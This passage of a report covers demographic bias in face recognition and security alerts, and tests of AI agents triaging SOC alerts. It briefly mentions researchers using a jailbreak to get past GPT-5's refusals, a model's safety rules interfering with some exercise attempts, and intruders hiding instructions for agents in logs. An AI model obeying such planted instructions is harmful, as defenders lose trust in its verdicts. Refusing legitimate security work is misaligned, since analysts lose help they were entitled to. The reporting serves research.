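| Precision | 23% | 3% |

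An innocent traveller is ten times as likely to set off an alert as an innocent colleague in the office. Both groups face the same number of attacks, so a difference in danger can't explain the gap. The company's overall false-positive rate, about 2.8%, would not show this gap. Travellers may also be less protected, because analysts who see 33 false alerts for every true one will probably stop taking travellers' alerts seriously.

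### How face recognition confuses people

The best measurements of such gaps come from face recognition. The software converts each photo to numbers and calculates how similar two faces are. A one-to-one comparison checks, for example, whether a traveller matches their passport photo. A one-to-many search compares one photo with every image in a database and returns those that score above a threshold. A false positive is a match between two different people.

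In 2019, NIST, the US standards institute, tested face recognition algorithms that developers had submitted. It found that false-positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. With good photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans.

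The gaps remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a continuing test that searches 858,098 visa-style photos against 727,975 photos from border crossings. It compares men and women born in four regions, because NIST has no finer records of ethnicity. One algorithm produced false matches about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. NIST sets the threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women give a false match, so that algorithm's rate for East Asian women would be around 40%. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

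Part of the 200-fold gap arises because the database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a mistake. Adjusting for this still leaves a roughly 60-fold gap.

Error rates also vary with age. In one-to-one comparisons, one algorithm mistook two different Nigerian women over 65 for the same person about once in 72 attempts. For Polish men aged 20 to 35, it made this mistake about once in 16,000 attempts.

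### The British police database

British police search for suspects by comparing photos from cameras, phones and social media with custody photos in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's software for *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, which showed equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. The volunteer was in the database for 3,513 searches but not for another 3,914, in which any match was false.

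| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.8 | Correct matches, threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 5.5% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

The false match rate for Black volunteers is around 140 times the rate for White volunteers, but that ratio is unreliable. The standard error for White volunteers is as large as their rate, which suggests that only one White volunteer had false matches. The difference is still far too big to be due to chance. Most of it comes from Black women, which a comparison by race alone would have missed.

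Raising the threshold to 0.9 eliminated false matches, and with them the inequality in who was falsely matched. But the software then missed 17% of the Black men it should have found, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

A false match puts someone whose custody photo is in the database at risk, since police may treat them as a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the search photo. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who would be wrongly matched if police searched for people in proportion to arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrested in the figures it used, but would make up 9% of the wrong top matches at a threshold of 0.7. The effect in practice could be quite different, because the real database is not evenly balanced like the test one.

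Police forces knew their facial recognition technology was biased and still wanted the more sensitive setting. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces complained because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A higher threshold flags fewer people, and some of those no longer flagged would have been innocent.

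The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the problem only shortly before the report came out. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents the elected police and crime commissioners, said police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that the commissioners knew of no individual harmed by the bias, but attributed this to luck. Trained operators check the matches before an investigating officer sees them, but the laboratory did not test how many errors the operators catch.

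### Do newer systems treat people more equally?

The database used an old version of Cognitec's software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated it several times since, with better results in NIST's tests. Grother, a NIST scientist, also shows that accuracy improved broadly up to 2026 and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. The Home Office has chosen a replacement made by Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the Idemia algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups.

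A finding of "no significant variation" can mean that the test was too small to detect any. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that scans faces in the street and alerts police when one matches a watchlist. The laboratory used recordings from 2022 of 401 volunteers walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. It ran the recordings against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photos, none of which showed the volunteers.

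At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software raised seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. They involved three volunteers: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The published rates imply that the woman set off five of them. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and classed the software as equitable at this setting. But with only three people affected, even a large difference would probably not have reached significance.

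At a threshold of 50, ten people set off 21 false alerts, and the differences between groups became significant. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for White volunteers. Police watchlists are smaller than the one in the test, and the laboratory assumes that false alerts fall in proportion to watchlist size. With 18,000 photos on the list, a Black woman would set off a false alert about once in 375 walks past the camera. National police guidance suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000, so the laboratory classed this setting as not equitable. With 1,800 photos, it classed the same threshold as equitable because false alerts would be rare for everyone, although the ratio between groups would be the same.

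*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, Science & Technology in Policing's short public summary of the test, gives the reassuring results for thresholds 55 and 63. It mentions that the laboratory also examined a threshold of 50 but omits those results.

The industry argues that ratios exaggerate the problem. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that was ten times as likely to confuse two Black women as two White men, but did so in only 0.1% of comparisons. That argument is good when a phone checks its owner's face but weaker for a search, because at 0.1% per comparison, searching 10,000 photos of Black women would give about ten false matches. Operators use stricter thresholds for large searches, but the British results show that a gap can remain at a setting that works well for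 White people.

The best current algorithms seem to have much smaller gaps, which makes large ones avoidable. Whether a particular person benefits depends on which version the police or shop has bought and which settings they use.

### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

The American drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for people it had judged likely to steal. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the system ran in hundreds of stores from October 2012 to July 2020. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to protect customers from the system's mistakes.

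Rite Aid's database included tens of thousands of low-quality images, some from security cameras and social media, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*. The FTC says the system matched customers with people whom staff had added to the database thousands of miles away, and flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. A nationwide list makes such errors likely because every extra face adds a chance of a false match, even though a shoplifter from Philadelphia rarely visits a store in Los Angeles.

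The human check was a shop employee, who received the alert and decided what to do. According to the State AG Report, some employees banned customers from the store, publicly accused them of past crimes, detained them or searched them. *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, says Rite Aid had not given employees even basic training to handle the alerts.

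Employees "recorded thousands of false positive match alerts", according to the FTC, as quoted by EPIC. The true number was probably higher, since an employee who believed a wrong alert had no reason to record it as false. The records could have warned Rite Aid that the system was unreliable. But according to Security Magazine, the FTC says the company failed to monitor the system's accuracy regularly, test it before using it, or ask its suppliers whether they had tested it.

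The FTC alleged that false matches were more likely in Rite Aid stores where Black or Asian people were the largest group in the community than in those where White people were. EPIC says Rite Aid also placed the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where White people were not the largest group. These effects multiply, so if a system makes three times as many errors per visit in one neighbourhood as in another and is twice as likely to be installed there, residents face six times the risk of a false match. Better software would reduce the difference in error rates but wouldn't change where systems are installed.

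Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had piloted the system in a limited number of stores and stopped before the FTC began investigating. It settled the case by accepting a five-year ban on using face recognition in its stores, so no court ruled on the evidence.

### Hundreds of people behind one internet address

In computer security, people who are wrongly flagged more than others often share a type of internet connection. Many websites respond to suspicious activity by blocking or slowing down the IP address it came from. They assume that the address belongs to one person or household, which is often wrong. IPv4, the older and still common kind of IP address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, and the world ran short in the early 2010s. Internet providers responded by putting hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address, a method called carrier-grade network address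 translation (CGNAT).

If one of those customers attacks a website and the site blocks the address, everyone else who shares it loses access too. The customers didn't choose to share an address and usually don't know that they do. Sharing is more common in poorer countries because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago.

Giotsas and Fayed, researchers at Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, measured the effect in *One IP address, many users*. Nothing in a visit shows whether an address is shared, so they first had to work out which ones were. They traced the routes that data took from more than 9,000 measuring devices, searched network names for terms such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPN services to collect their addresses. This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and nearly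 900,000 that were not shared on this scale. A model trained on these examples identified the type of address correctly 98% of the time.

The researchers then compared how websites treated CGNAT addresses with how they treated others:

| | CGNAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests from bots, median address | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Requests from bots, average | 7% | 13.1% |
| How often websites limited their requests | Three times as often | – |

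The gap came from limits that websites that use Cloudflare had set. Cloudflare's own bot detection did not seem biased against shared addresses. In a talk about the work, Giotsas (2025) reported that CGNAT addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared addresses. A site that allows, say, 100 requests a minute from each address will therefore cut off a busy shared address even if everyone behind it is browsing normally.

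Shared addresses hit limits three times as often as other addresses. This rate matters most to users, because a limit affects everyone behind the address at that moment. Shared addresses also send 16 times the traffic, so they may not fare worse per request. The study does not show how many people lost access or how many of the limits stopped real attacks.

Networks in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia rely most heavily on CGNAT, and African addresses also have more users each. A website owner in London who applies the same limit to every address worldwide may block far more people in Lagos than in Leeds without receiving a complaint.

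Complaining is hard in any case. In July 2025, a network operator told a mailing list for network engineers that users of its IP addresses had been getting captchas for about a month (Müller Aguilar, 2025). Cloudflare's support staff referred the operator to the websites, which referred it back to Cloudflare.

### VPN users, travellers and people who write imperfect English

A VPN also puts many people behind one address. Cloudflare gives the example of a company whose employees all use the same VPN, so a burst of ordinary visits looks like a bot. Someone using a VPN for privacy can usually switch it off when a website blocks them, but an employee may have to keep it on, and a CGNAT customer can't switch off CGNAT. Websites have more reason to suspect VPN traffic than CGNAT traffic, because attackers use VPNs to hide their location.

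Travellers have a similar problem with logins. Under Microsoft's "new country" rule, who gets flagged depends partly on colleagues' habits. In a British company where many people holiday in Spain, an employee visiting family in Ghana is more likely to trigger the rule than one on holiday in Spain. Thurner and colleagues heard from a security chief whose company has also automated the next step, using a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts, which resemble Microsoft's "atypical travel" alerts. There seem to be no published error rates for different groups of travellers, so the size of this bias is unknown.

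The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed had noticed bias mainly in phishing detection, where models flagged messages for broken English or foreign-language patterns. Criminals' messages sometimes contain poor English, as do those of honest suppliers and job applicants working in a second language. If a filter quarantines their messages, these suppliers and applicants may lose a contract or an interview without knowing why.

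### Where the differences come from

Face-recognition algorithms mistake one person for another more often in some groups, partly because developers trained them on too few faces from those groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that this can make two strangers from one group score higher for similarity, on average, than two strangers from another. These false matches occur even with excellent photos. Poor photos mainly cause missed matches, for example when bad lighting underexposes dark skin or a camera at the wrong height photographs a very tall person at an angle.

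The system flags people whose match scores reach a threshold, so differences in scores between groups lead to differences in how they are treated. Suppliers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, and a customer may get many more false matches than expected if its population differs from the one in the trials. NIST advises setting the threshold for the group with the highest false-positive rate. This reduces false matches for everyone but also causes the system to miss more real matches, as the missed matches in the British test show.

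Who is put in the database also matters. NIST gives a simplified example with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software is 100 times as likely to confuse two women as two men. Although women are the minority, 1,000 searches for women who are not in the database give about 200 false matches, while 1,000 such searches for men give eight. Adding more women to the database would widen the gap.

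In computer security, some groups are wrongly flagged more often usually because defenders rely on a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what they want to know. They may use an IP address as a proxy for a person, location for identity, or clumsy English for dishonesty. Each proxy works reasonably well on average but fails for people whose address, location or English is unusual. Collecting more data of the same kind won't help much. To tell whether 1,000 visitors who share an address are one bot, a website's operators need other evidence, such as a separate login for each visitor.

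### Equal error rates or equal precision?

A detector is harder to make fair when real threats are more common in one group, because two reasonable standards of fairness then conflict. Innocent people in every group should face the same risk of a false alert, and alerts should be equally likely to be correct for every group (equal precision).

Suppose attackers are behind 100 of every 10,000 logins through a VPN but only 10 of every 10,000 from home connections, and the detector catches 90% of them in both groups (again, the numbers are invented):

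| | VPN | Home, same false-positive rate | Home, same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| False alerts | 99 | 100 | 10 |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 48% | 8% | 48% |

When the false-positive rates are equal, nearly half of the VPN alerts are real, but only one in twelve home alerts is. An analyst would reasonably pay less attention to the home alerts. Making them as reliable as the VPN alerts requires cutting their false-positive rate to 0.1%. An innocent VPN user is then ten times as likely as an innocent home user to be flagged.

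Rearranging the formula for precision shows that this isn't a quirk of the numbers:

false-positive rate = recall × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a detector has the same recall and precision for two groups with different base rates, its false-positive rates for those groups must differ, unless it raises no false alerts. A more accurate detector narrows the gap in absolute terms but can't close it.

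The better standard depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst spends five minutes checking it and the user never notices, equal precision is a reasonable aim because it makes good use of the analyst's time. If software locks the account immediately, a mistake shuts out an innocent user, so equal false-positive rates matter more.

Base rates can also be unreliable, because an organisation finds more threats where it looks harder. A chain that puts cameras mainly in certain neighbourhoods will record more shoplifters there, and could then cite those records as a reason to keep the cameras. The conflict also doesn't excuse every gap between groups. In the British police test, the search photos came from volunteers who were not in the database, so every match was wrong, regardless of any group's crime rate.

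### Why few security teams worry about bias

In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, practitioners engaged with bias less than with most other risks. Many dismissed it, and one security chief said that a "technical system is not biased" unless someone builds the bias in. Those who worried about bias mostly feared that a model would favour common attacks and miss rare ones, which is a different problem from treating people unequally.

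Much of threat detection may not disadvantage any particular group, because it deals with files, servers and network traffic, and a wrongly quarantined program harms whoever happens to use it. Many alerts also go to an analyst first, so an unfair alert may not harm the person it concerns.

The security chief's general claim is wrong, though. As far as anyone knows, nobody deliberately built the gaps into the face-recognition algorithms. The websites that limited shared addresses were probably just trying to stop bots. In both cases, people found the bias by measuring it. Cloudflare first had to build a model to identify which users to compare.

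Most security teams have nothing similar. Bromiley's survey found that few teams formally track their AI's false-positive rate, and a team without an overall rate can't compare groups. The interviewees are also unlikely to include many of the people who suffer these errors. Most were Western Europeans, who seldom have to share an IP address with a thousand other people or worry that a filter will flag their English as a scam.

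For alerts about people's logins, emails and connections, the lack of concern therefore seems to come more from a lack of measurement than from evidence of low risk. Measuring would not always require sensitive data. A company may not know its employees' ethnicity, but its logs already record the country, the network and whether someone used a VPN. Analysts could check a sample of alerts from each group and compare the number of false alerts with the group's number of legitimate logins. Within a few months, this would show whether staff in a Nairobi office were being locked out five times as often as those in Leeds.

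## How reliably do AI agents triage alerts on their own?

Vendors offer overstretched security teams AI agents, promising that the agents will investigate every alert and close the harmless ones. Most published tests date from 2025 and 2026, and their results range from near-perfect accuracy to missing more than two thirds of attack alerts.

### From alert to verdict

A triage agent works in a loop: it reads the alert, requests a search, reads what comes back, and either searches again or gives a verdict. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe an agent they built for the SOC of a large university. For an alert about traffic to a suspicious outside address, it might proceed like this:

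1. It looks up the address in threat-intelligence services, which keep records of addresses that attackers have used.
2. It searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted the outside one at the time of the alert.
3. It checks which device was using that internal address, and who owns the device.
4. It writes a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommendation.

This agent can only read data, and an analyst makes the final decision. An agent working alone would close the alert or escalate it.

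Letting models choose searches can make their verdicts far more accurate. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small models an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of network logs from a half hour in which an attacker was guessing passwords on a web server. With only this information, no model called the activity malicious in 400 runs. When the models could choose searches, 370 of 400 runs gave the right verdict, in some cases after finding 286 failed logins for a single user.

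The models were less decisive about a harmless half hour on the same server. They labelled it benign in 226 of 400 runs, uncertain in 172 and malicious in two. GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time but also labelled the harmless period uncertain every time, so analysts would still have had to check all of its harmless alerts. Every run used one of the same two periods, so the results show how consistent the models are but give little indication of how they would handle other alerts.

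### Five ways to investigate 1,247 alerts

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), from Virginia Tech, Google and North Carolina State University, ran a larger test in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs from a staged attack through a working SIEM. The agent receives one alert and has to find all other evidence itself by searching for related alerts, following a user or address through the logs, or looking for unusual patterns. It then closes or escalates the alert.

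Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity, such as successful email logins. The researchers tried five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Method | What the agent does | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
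| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers questions to check its verdict, then revises it | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method missed the fewest attacks and processed the least text, about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification, which missed the most. Direct-Prompt closed two in five of the attack alerts, even though it was right about 93% of all alerts.

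The methods often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attacks, 26 were missed by all five methods and only 32 were caught by all five. So for most attack alerts, an agent could find enough evidence to escalate, but whether it did depended on how it investigated.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Many agents treated an empty search result as evidence of safety. The ReAct agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result may also mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong computer.

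This habit is hard to notice because it usually gives the right answer. Across the five methods, agents that found no records correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts. The empty searches may not have caused all 211 errors, since a single probing request leaves few traces and is hard to judge anyway. Agents did find records for the other 391 attack alerts they missed, so better searching alone would not solve the problem.

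Language models show a similar weakness when they check code. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models false notes about whether code was safe. When the notes wrongly said that code was safe, the models' detection rate for real flaws fell by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models checked them more carefully.

Asking an agent to review its own verdicts with Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong. With Self-Refine, the agent mostly erred by escalating harmless alerts. With Chain-of-Verification, it closed alerts for real attacks, which cut the number it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent changed its verdict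 after rereading the same evidence, without finding any new records.

None of the five methods also required agents to investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. Closing should take more work, because nobody may ever look at the alert again. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one, and three of the other four methods showed the same pattern. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because an agent that finds suspicious records has a reason to escalate.

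### AIDA's four roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these failures. It divides the work among four roles, with a shared record of the evidence that they can add to but not rewrite:

- The Strategist decides what to search for, with up to five searches per round, and then commits to a verdict that cites the evidence.
- The Executor runs the searches. It is ordinary software without a language model, and it records whether a search failed or ran properly and found nothing.
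- The Adversary checks the verdict against the evidence without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that important evidence is missing.
- The Judge makes the final decision or asks for another round, up to a maximum of three. It requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven logins to the same email account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary countered that no attempts had failed and that every login came from the same address inside the network, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert as harmless.

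Using the same model and alerts as the other methods, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 230 alerts to analysts, 18.4% of the total, of which 218 were from the attack and 12 were harmless. Direct-Prompt sent only 135, so analysts would read 95 more alerts with AIDA, 84 of them from the attack. AIDA costs about 11 cents per alert, against roughly 2 cents for Direct-Prompt. At 3,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost about $330 daily.

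The debate between the roles probably deserves little credit for the extra attacks caught. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, and each time it correctly closed a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate. The Strategist had therefore already identified all 218 attack alerts by itself. A smaller test, with 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones, points the same way:

| Version | Attack alerts missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Tokens per alert |
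|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attack alerts as the full team while using less than a fifth of the tokens. The other roles mainly reduced false escalations. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but removing the Judge from the full team made the results significantly worse.

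The Strategist's advantage over the simpler agents may come largely from its instructions, which state that a missed attack is far worse than a wrong escalation, that a search that finds nothing does not show that an alert is benign, and that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself. The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. Giving all five simpler methods the same advice would show how much dividing the work into roles adds.

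### One scenario and two rules

The main test covers a single scenario, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that react to web-server errors. The attacker triggered them by scanning a website. None of the harmless alerts came from those rules, so a simple filter that escalated every alert from the two rules and closed everything else would have caught those 220 attack alerts with no false escalations, beating AIDA. The filter would work badly on a real network, where broken links cause similar errors. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a more varied workload.

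AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts about website scans, but only one of the other five. It missed all three alerts about scans for other services and one of two about the attacker gaining higher privileges on a computer. Five alerts are too few to estimate how often AIDA misses these other types, but an analyst would probably rather miss dozens of website scan alerts than the one privilege alert it missed.

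Counting individual alerts may also exaggerate the harm of a miss. All 225 alerts belonged to one attack campaign, and an analyst who received the 134 that Direct-Prompt escalated would very likely have discovered the campaign. Yang and colleagues counted only successful attacks, so closing an alert about a website scan that produced only errors would not be a miss by their standard.

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on a second scenario from the same family of recordings, with 337 alerts. Twenty of them came from a more varied attack that included password cracking and data theft. AIDA missed one of those 20 and wrongly escalated two harmless alerts. This is encouraging, but 20 attack alerts is a small sample, and the researchers did not run the five simpler methods for comparison.

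Attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the main test, far more than most SOCs see. If AIDA kept the same error rates at a company where 100 of 100,000 alerts came from attacks, it would catch 97 of the 100, miss three and wrongly escalate about 1,170 harmless alerts. Analysts would have nearly 99% fewer alerts to read, but only about one in 13 of the alerts they read would come from an attack.

### Other tests of alert triage

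*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results. The team, from Concordia University and Defence Research and Development Canada, tested four models on 135 alerts, 55 real and 80 false. Each alert came with a file of the surrounding network traffic.

| Model | Real alerts missed (of 55) | False alerts judged real (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 1 | 7 |
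| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 34 |

GPT-5 judged 132 of the 135 alerts correctly. Its task was easier than the one in ALERT-BENCH because it already had the relevant file and did not have to search four days of logs for evidence. Better models probably also explain some of the difference in results, since GPT-4o-mini did much worse than GPT-5 on the same files.

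The same researchers gave models 25 complete incidents to investigate, with several questions about each. The best model answered every question correctly for only eight incidents. Recognising a real attack seems considerably easier than working out everything the attacker did. GPT-5 also refused some of the work until the researchers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety rules), which a SOC could hardly rely on.

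*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at George Mason University and the vendor Fluency Security, used investigations from real SOCs. Like AIDA, its system divides the work among several agents: one identifies the type of alert, others gather evidence and another writes the verdict. Compared with a single agent that had the same tools, the multi-agent system raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78 and lowered the reported false-positive rate from 24.9% to 14.2%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. The multi-agent system took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds.

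These figures are hard to interpret. The main text does not identify the model or give the number of alerts tested, though the full data set contains several thousand investigations. It also omits the share of real threats that CORTEX missed, which matters most if an agent is to close alerts by itself. CORTEX's answers were scored against the verdicts of completed SOC investigations, and Liu and Wang's study of incident grades suggests that such verdicts partly reflect each organisation's habits.

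None of these tests had human analysts judge the same alerts, so they can't show whether an agent misses more than a tired Tier 1 analyst would. They also didn't include attackers who try to mislead the agent. An intruder controls some of the text that ends up in the logs, such as file names, and could hide instructions for the agent there. Eilertsen et al. and Wei et al. acknowledge this risk but leave it for future work.

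### Seven opposite verdicts at a university

Banstola and colleagues studied their agent on live alerts between April and July 2026. Six experienced analysts used it for 108 tickets they chose themselves. The agent mostly ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that the SOC could host itself.

The agent and the analyst reached the same verdict on 72 tickets. On another 29, only one of them was uncertain. On the remaining seven, the agent classified the activity as malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

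Banstola and colleagues, from the University of South Florida and Cyber Florida, consider only one of the seven a clear error by the agent. In that case, a computer had contacted a harmless website that tells visitors their internet address. Some malware also uses such sites, and the alert linked to a malware sample as background information. The agent wrote its report as if that sample had been found on the computer.

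The researchers class the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when the traffic matches a known malware pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the analysts closed the tickets. The agent may have correctly identified attempted attacks that needed no further action.

The agent was uncertain about another 40 tickets, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those were benign triggers of the same kind, set off by a service that lets people make their own computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students at the university often use such services, but the agent lacked this information.

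This agent erred towards escalating alerts, while those in ALERT-BENCH erred towards closing them. The instructions and the mix of alerts may explain part of the difference, but the model can also matter. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with other models on the smaller set of 300 alerts, GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 of the 54 attack alerts, while Gemma4 31B missed none but escalated 31 harmless alerts. A company that replaces only the model behind its agent could therefore get a very different balance of missed attacks and false alarms.

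No analyst at the university changed a benign verdict to a malicious one. This is only weak evidence that the agent missed nothing, because its report may have influenced the analysts, who could read it before deciding, and nobody independently re-examined the tickets.

### Results for newer models

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, tested newer models in July 2026 on a public training exercise from Splunk, which makes a SIEM. The exercise has 31 scored questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. Each model attempted every question three times. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct in 97.8% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 in 96.8% and Claude Fable 5 in 95.7%. Fable 5's safety rules interfered with five of its 93 attempts.

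These scores do not show how well the models would triage alerts. The questions are about attacks already known to have happened, so a model never has to decide whether to close an alert. The exercise is also several years old, and some models could answer many of the questions without seeing any logs, which suggests that the answers were in their training data.

The test supports ALERT-BENCH's finding that more effort doesn't necessarily help. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although the model made nearly 500 more tool calls. Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the fewest tool calls of the leading models.

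No published test seems to have had the newest models close or escalate alerts on their own. They would probably do better than GPT-4.1, since Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model small enough to run on a single graphics card, already matches GPT-4.1 in AIDA.

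## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

An AI agent that wrongly closes real attacks does less harm if an analyst reads its verdicts and corrects them. In Darktrace's survey, 70% of organisations required a person to approve what their AI proposed. People do catch some errors quickly, as the three reviewers at Kenwood High School did with the false gun alert, but few researchers have measured how often this happens in security work. Rheault et al. (2026), in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, call human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated safeguard in their field, investigations based on public sources. They found only one directly relevant result, from a small study in which ten expert reviewers judged deceptive threat reports to be genuine as often as they did authentic ones.

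### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Liu and Gao distinguish two resulting errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when an analyst disables the accountant's account because an agent mistook her hotel login for a thief's. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag. If the agent raises no alarm about a real thief, the analyst may never look at the login. A wrong verdict of "harmless" has elements of both, because the analyst follows bad advice and misses an attack.

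Much of the laboratory evidence may overstate automation bias among trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and good reason to finish quickly. Experts doing something close to their real job showed a much weaker bias or none. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with members of the public on an identification task. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 60% lower, after adjusting for factors such as age and trust in AI.

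AI advice can also discourage people from admitting doubt. In an experiment with 863 people, it cut the share of questions on which they withheld judgement by about 30 percentage points (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Raising the stakes did not significantly change this effect. In a SOC, not knowing is usually a reason to escalate, so an analyst given AI advice might close a case they would otherwise have asked a colleague about.

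### Microsoft's trial with planted errors

The best evidence about security analysts comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft and tested the company's own agent, which judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft into three groups:

- 52 analysts worked without the agent.
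- 56 saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The emails it called malicious came first.
- 59 received their emails in the same order but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. They could examine screenshots, attachments and lists of links. Those who made an honest effort earned between $35 and $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A malicious email was worth four times as many points as a harmless one.

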